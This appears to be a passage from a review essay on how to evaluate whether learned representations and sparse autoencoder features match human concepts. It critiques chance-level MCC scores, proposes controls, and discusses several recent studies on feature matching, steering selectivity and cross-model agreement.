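Joshi and colleagues give a formula that puts the chance score for m units and n samples at roughly √(2 ln m / n), which depends much more on n than on the ratio of units to samples. This suggests a different conclusion from theirs, which is that the ratio determines this error and that the MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. The value they list for a ratio of one half, 0.48, corresponds to ten units and 20 samples. With 500 units and 1,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 0.11. For a language model with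 4,096 units and 400 samples, it gives about 0.2, which is still enough to mislead but far below 0.83. Scoring the same number of random units on the same number of samples, which Joshi and colleagues also recommend, is safer than relying on the ratio.

The study has limits that matter for D2. Joshi and colleagues left out noisy encoders and discrete factors, and did not examine how often the failures occur in trained encoders. Where one unit encoded one factor invertibly, the map was smooth and therefore monotone, so the experiments never included anything like the shuffled sizes. They are mainly evidence about how well the scores detect mixing, missing factors and chance matches.

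### What a defensible evaluation would report

Researchers who claim semantic alignment should first report a separate result for each factor, because an average of 0.51 can come from one perfect unit and one useless one. Each result would compare the prediction error on new samples with the error from always guessing the factor's average value. The researchers would also name any factor that no unit tracks, and report the type of probe, the number of units and the number of samples.

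Evidence for D1 should come from changing factors independently. IRS or a similar worst-case measure shows how far each unit moves when its own factor stays fixed. If the data contain only correlated factors and nobody can vary them separately, the researcher should report D1 as untested, however high the MCC is.

For D2, a plot of the unit's average reading against its factor is more informative than any single score because it shows reversals, flat stretches and steep curves. The rank correlation of the averages can summarise the plot. Factors without an order, such as shape, instead need a table of which reading stands for which category. Circular factors, such as hue, need a joint test of the units that encode them.

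Two controls would make the scores easier to trust. The first is to score random units, which shows how much of a score could be due to chance. The second is to score a copy of the representation in which each unit's readings are shuffled consistently, so that equal readings stay equal. This shows whether the score responds to D2 at all. If the shuffled copy scores as well as the original, the score is no evidence that a person could read the units.

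## Whether sparse autoencoder features match human concepts

Comparing a representation with random units is especially important for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary of thousands of features has many chances to match a concept by accident. Interpretability researchers hope that each feature will be monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one thing. But ordinary training uses no concept labels and rewards only accurate reconstruction of a model's activations with few active features, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature corresponds to anything people have a word for.

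### Features that respond to one thing

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on sentence embeddings, which are lists of 1,024 numbers that each represent a whole sentence. One feature responds to the word "Ajax", whether it means a football club, a warship or a hero of the Trojan War. Another groups the translation software Rosetta with a school called Rosemont Elementary. Each of these features seems to respond to a single string of letters, which isn't a concept people use to think about football or schools. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

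Training a sparse autoencoder to use few active features can produce unfamiliar features. Suppose pictures show red or blue squares and hearts, and a model represents each picture by adding a direction for its colour to a direction for its shape. One dictionary could contain the features "red", "blue", "square" and "heart", two of which are active for every picture. Another could contain one feature for each combination, such as "red square", so that only one is active per picture. Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combinations because fewer features are active.

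The "red square" feature is monosemantic in the sense that it responds to one kind of picture. But it fails D1 if the concepts are colour and shape, because changing either one switches it off. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary would need 20 entries to represent each colour and shape separately and 100 to represent every combination, so a larger dictionary has more room for combinations.

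Training may also have several equally good solutions. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that standard sparse autoencoders do not guarantee unique features. For a modified version, they prove that the hidden variables behind the activations can be recovered up to order and scale, assuming among other things that the activations are a linear mixture of these variables and that the variables influence one another sparsely. Such recovery would make the features a more trustworthy description of the activations, but the hidden variables still need not be human concepts.

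### Matching a person and describing the model

Marconato and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an explanation can match a doctor's vocabulary without being faithful to the network it explains. The "Ajax" feature matches no useful concept, but it could still be faithful, meaning that it reflects something the model represents and uses.

Semantic alignment and disentanglement do not always occur together, as a study of satellite data shows. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images of each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. The study's main dictionary has 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active per square.

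They compared each feature with 14 published maps of land cover, soil, climate and similar properties. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. For each class, they calculated the probability that the feature is stronger at a random place inside the class than at a random place outside it, which would be 0.5 by chance. A feature matched a group if this probability reached 0.65 for at least one of the group's classes. Features that marked a class by being weaker inside it than outside also counted.

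The original 64 numbers matched a median of 12 groups each. The dictionary had 672 live features, meaning features that separated at least one class better than chance. Of these, 80% matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one, so the combined figure of 88% matching at most one group overstates the improvement.

Benson and colleagues also trained a control whose decoder consisted of fixed random directions, so that only the encoder could learn.

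| Dictionary | Live features | Share matching at most one group | Features matching any group | Variance left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 672 | 88% | 136 | 2.7% |
| Random | 974 | 89% | 234 | 22% |

The random dictionary did as well as the learned one on the count of groups, and more of its features matched a listed concept. The learned dictionary reconstructed the embeddings much better, which is a minimum requirement for faithfulness, but this did not bring more matches to the listed concepts. It had a slight advantage on two other measures of concept matching.

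Benson and colleagues attribute the similar counts to sparsity. If a feature is active in a share p of a class and nowhere else, its score is 0.5 + p/2, so it must be active in at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. The average feature is active in 1.6% of all places. Most features therefore match no group, and few match several, regardless of what the dictionary has learned.

The same arithmetic means that the 80% can include features with human meaning. A feature that always responded to one kind of forest, covering 10% of all forest, and never to anything else would score 0.55 and count as matching nothing, though an ecologist might recognise it immediately.

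### Changing one attribute in a picture

A feature can also match a label only because of a correlation in the data, for example if most birds with spotted breasts belong to one species. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested for this by changing one attribute at a time, like turning one knob in the name-transfer game.

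Researchers trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the embeddings of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each of 312 attributes people had labelled in bird photographs, they searched for up to three features that together were active when the attribute was present. They then used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures meant to differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast. Another 2,534 pairs showed everyday scenes with and without one kind of object.

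The score rises when features matched to an added attribute switch on and when features matched to a removed attribute switch off. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds, where every edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on the scenes, where objects are only removed. Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero.

With CLIP, the results depended on the type of sparse autoencoder. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each picture, the match to the bird labels improved up to 2,048 features. The features responded most reliably to edits that changed only the labelled attribute when the dictionary was much smaller, and the response fell sharply as it grew further. For two other types, the match and the response rose and fell together, and for a fourth the response stayed roughly level.

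On the everyday scenes, the response eventually declined in three of the four types as the dictionary grew, while the match to the labels stayed steady or improved. In the Matryoshka type, which trains a small dictionary nested inside a larger one, the response kept improving up to 2,048 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is sensible for these data sets, but the best size varied too much to give a general rule.

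The score measures whether the right features respond but doesn't test whether all the others remain stable. In a separate check, features matched to unchanged attributes did remain stable. Some edits also changed more than they should have. When people re-examined a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected 10.7%.

All the dictionaries matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings and labels. Small sets of features therefore failed to capture some of the embeddings' information about the attributes. The study also treated every feature as either on or off, so it provides evidence about D1 but not about D2, which requires a feature's strength to rise steadily with a concept.

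### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Adjusting a feature that tracks one concept may still change several concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both which concepts features track and which concepts change when the features are adjusted, using the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 training sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could also control how often particular values of these concepts occurred together.

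They found that most features were sensitive to only one concept, and that simple classifiers could recover the concepts almost perfectly from the features. But each concept was spread over several features. When a classifier could use only a limited number of features, its performance generally kept improving until it had about ten.

To test how well features control concepts, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as past tense, and raised it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how far each concept had shifted. The selectivity score is the intended shift divided by the sum of the shifts in all the other concepts' values.

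With nearly uncorrelated concepts, a standard sparse autoencoder on Gemma scored 0.25 on average, so the side effects added up to roughly four times the intended effect. The highest average for any autoencoder in the comparison was 0.84. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was still smaller than the intended one, but a user who increased "past tense" could expect the sentiment or domain to shift as well.

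Each feature's own direction influenced several concepts in the later layers. Interference between features does not explain this, because when the researchers changed two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. D1 could not have revealed the problem because it covers only how a concept affects a unit, not what the unit affects afterwards. Mueller and colleagues note earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are largely different from those that control it in the output. If so, naming a feature correctly does not show that it explains the model's answer.

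The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and setting a feature to five times its highest normal activation is a drastic change. Sentiment runs from negative through neutral to positive, but the correlation test split it into yes-or-no variables, so it did not check whether any single feature rose along that scale. Classifiers trained on labels clearly outperformed the sparse autoencoders on known concepts, unless two concepts almost always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

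### Reserving features for named concepts

Supervision can also shape the dictionary of features itself. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model learned to answer questions about six facts for each person, such as their university or city of birth. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's activations in two stages.

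The first stage was ordinary training for reconstruction. The second reserved one feature, called a slot, for each of the six kinds of fact and left 10,000 other features free. It added three goals:

- The slot for the fact in question should be the most active of the six.
- The slots should not correlate with the free features.
- The slot's activation should help to predict the answer.

By the study's measure, each concept was spread over hundreds to thousands of features before supervision and about one afterwards. The measure takes each feature's average activation on questions about a concept, converts the averages into shares and calculates how many equally active features would give the same spread. A feature that is active on every question therefore counts towards every concept, even though it doesn't help to tell them apart. This helps to explain why the figure before supervision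 is so much higher than the ten features that Mueller and colleagues found sufficient for detection.

The published formula also covers only the reserved slots, for which the result could never exceed six, so it is unclear whether the figure of about one accounts for the free features. Other results show more directly that supervision worked. At layer 6, in the middle of the network, the correct slot was the most active for all held-out questions in familiar wording and for 91% of questions in new wording. Without the first goal, accuracy fell to chance level, one in six.

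The slots also gave the researchers some control over the answers. For example, when they strengthened the university slot, GPT-2 answered a date-of-birth question with "Wesleyan University". Such swaps produced the right fact about the right person in 85% of trials according to the detailed results, but 94.8% according to the abstract.

These gains require a label for every training question and a list of concepts fixed in advance. They also weakened on harder questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots identified both relationships perfectly, but swapping one of them produced the right answer only 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The effect of supervision on reconstruction is unclear. Yang and colleagues report a much larger error at layer 6 than at the first layer, but this could be due to differences between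 the layers rather than supervision.

The third goal may also make the slots harder to read, because it trains a single number, the activation of the university slot, to predict the first part of the university's name. Different activations could then stand for different universities in an arbitrary order. A person could still learn from the slot that a question is about a university, but a higher value would not mean "more about universities".

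AlignSAE's slots match human concepts because its training uses labels to assign each concept to a slot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one arrangement results from this training and does not necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. The successful swaps show that the slots' directions can influence the model, but not that GPT-2 relies on six separate variables when nobody intervenes.

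### Agreement between models

A feature that appears in several models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways in which the features of two models can agree. Translation means that encoding an image with the first model's features and decoding the result with the second model's dictionary gives the second model's representation of that image. Concept consistency means that the same image activates the same features with the same strength in both encoders.

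They trained sparse autoencoders on three image models and scored the features for quality and for both kinds of agreement:

| Training goals | Feature quality | Translation | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction only | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 |
| All three, with few matched images | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

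In the last row, the researchers matched only one image in a thousand across the models. For the other images, they required only that the overall distributions agree. Training for one kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other, although the two are equivalent under ideal conditions.

The models could have learned the same concepts despite the zero in the first row, because the definition compares features position by position and separately trained dictionaries order their features arbitrarily. Two dictionaries could both contain a feature for wheels, at position 12 in one and position 900 in the other, and still not meet the definition.

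High consistency between models doesn't establish that their features match human concepts. Two models that both recover red, green and blue intensities agree perfectly, but someone who thinks in hues needs a formula to read either one. Dhimoila and colleagues had no list of true concepts for the real images and relied on indirect measures of feature quality. Their results are evidence about what models share, and testing whether the shared features match human concepts would require people's judgments or labels.

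### Features for concepts that nobody has listed

Defenders of unsupervised features can reply that a low match to a fixed list is not a failure. If researchers already knew every concept a model uses, they could train classifiers for those concepts and would not need a sparse autoencoder. Its purpose is to reveal concepts they did not think to label, including machine concepts that people have no words for yet. Klotz and colleagues accept that their method cannot match a feature to a concept missing from the labels. They suspect that some unmatched features capture backgrounds or low-level image properties that the model relies on.

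The reply is right that a feature's failure to match a human concept proves little. But unmatched features are not necessarily discoveries, because the random dictionary in the satellite study also had hundreds of them. To show convincingly that a feature represents an unfamiliar concept, researchers need evidence that it is not an arbitrary pattern.

Benson and colleagues examined three hand-picked features that respond to woody vegetation, looking at the 2,000 places where each was most active. For one feature, 80% of these places had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate, and for the third, 39% had a hot semi-arid climate. The features seemed to divide woody vegetation into natural subtypes without any labels.

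However, when Benson and colleagues randomly divided forests into compact areas of the same size, those areas matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did. Neighbouring places tend to share a climate, so almost any compact region will look like a meaningful type. They conclude that field data are needed to show whether the features separate kinds of vegetation or only parts of the world.

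In a stronger test, a person would study some examples of a feature, describe it, and then predict where it will be active in new data. These predictions should be better than people's predictions for features from a random dictionary. Success would show that people can learn the feature even if no existing word fits it. The chess grandmasters who improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts provide evidence of this kind, although those concepts did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

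The feature should also reappear, possibly in a different position, when researchers retrain the dictionary with a different random seed. To show that the feature is faithful, they would have to alter it inside the model and check that the output changes as the person's description predicts, with few side effects. A feature that passed these tests but was missing from an annotator's list would be a real discovery about the model and would show that the list was incomplete.
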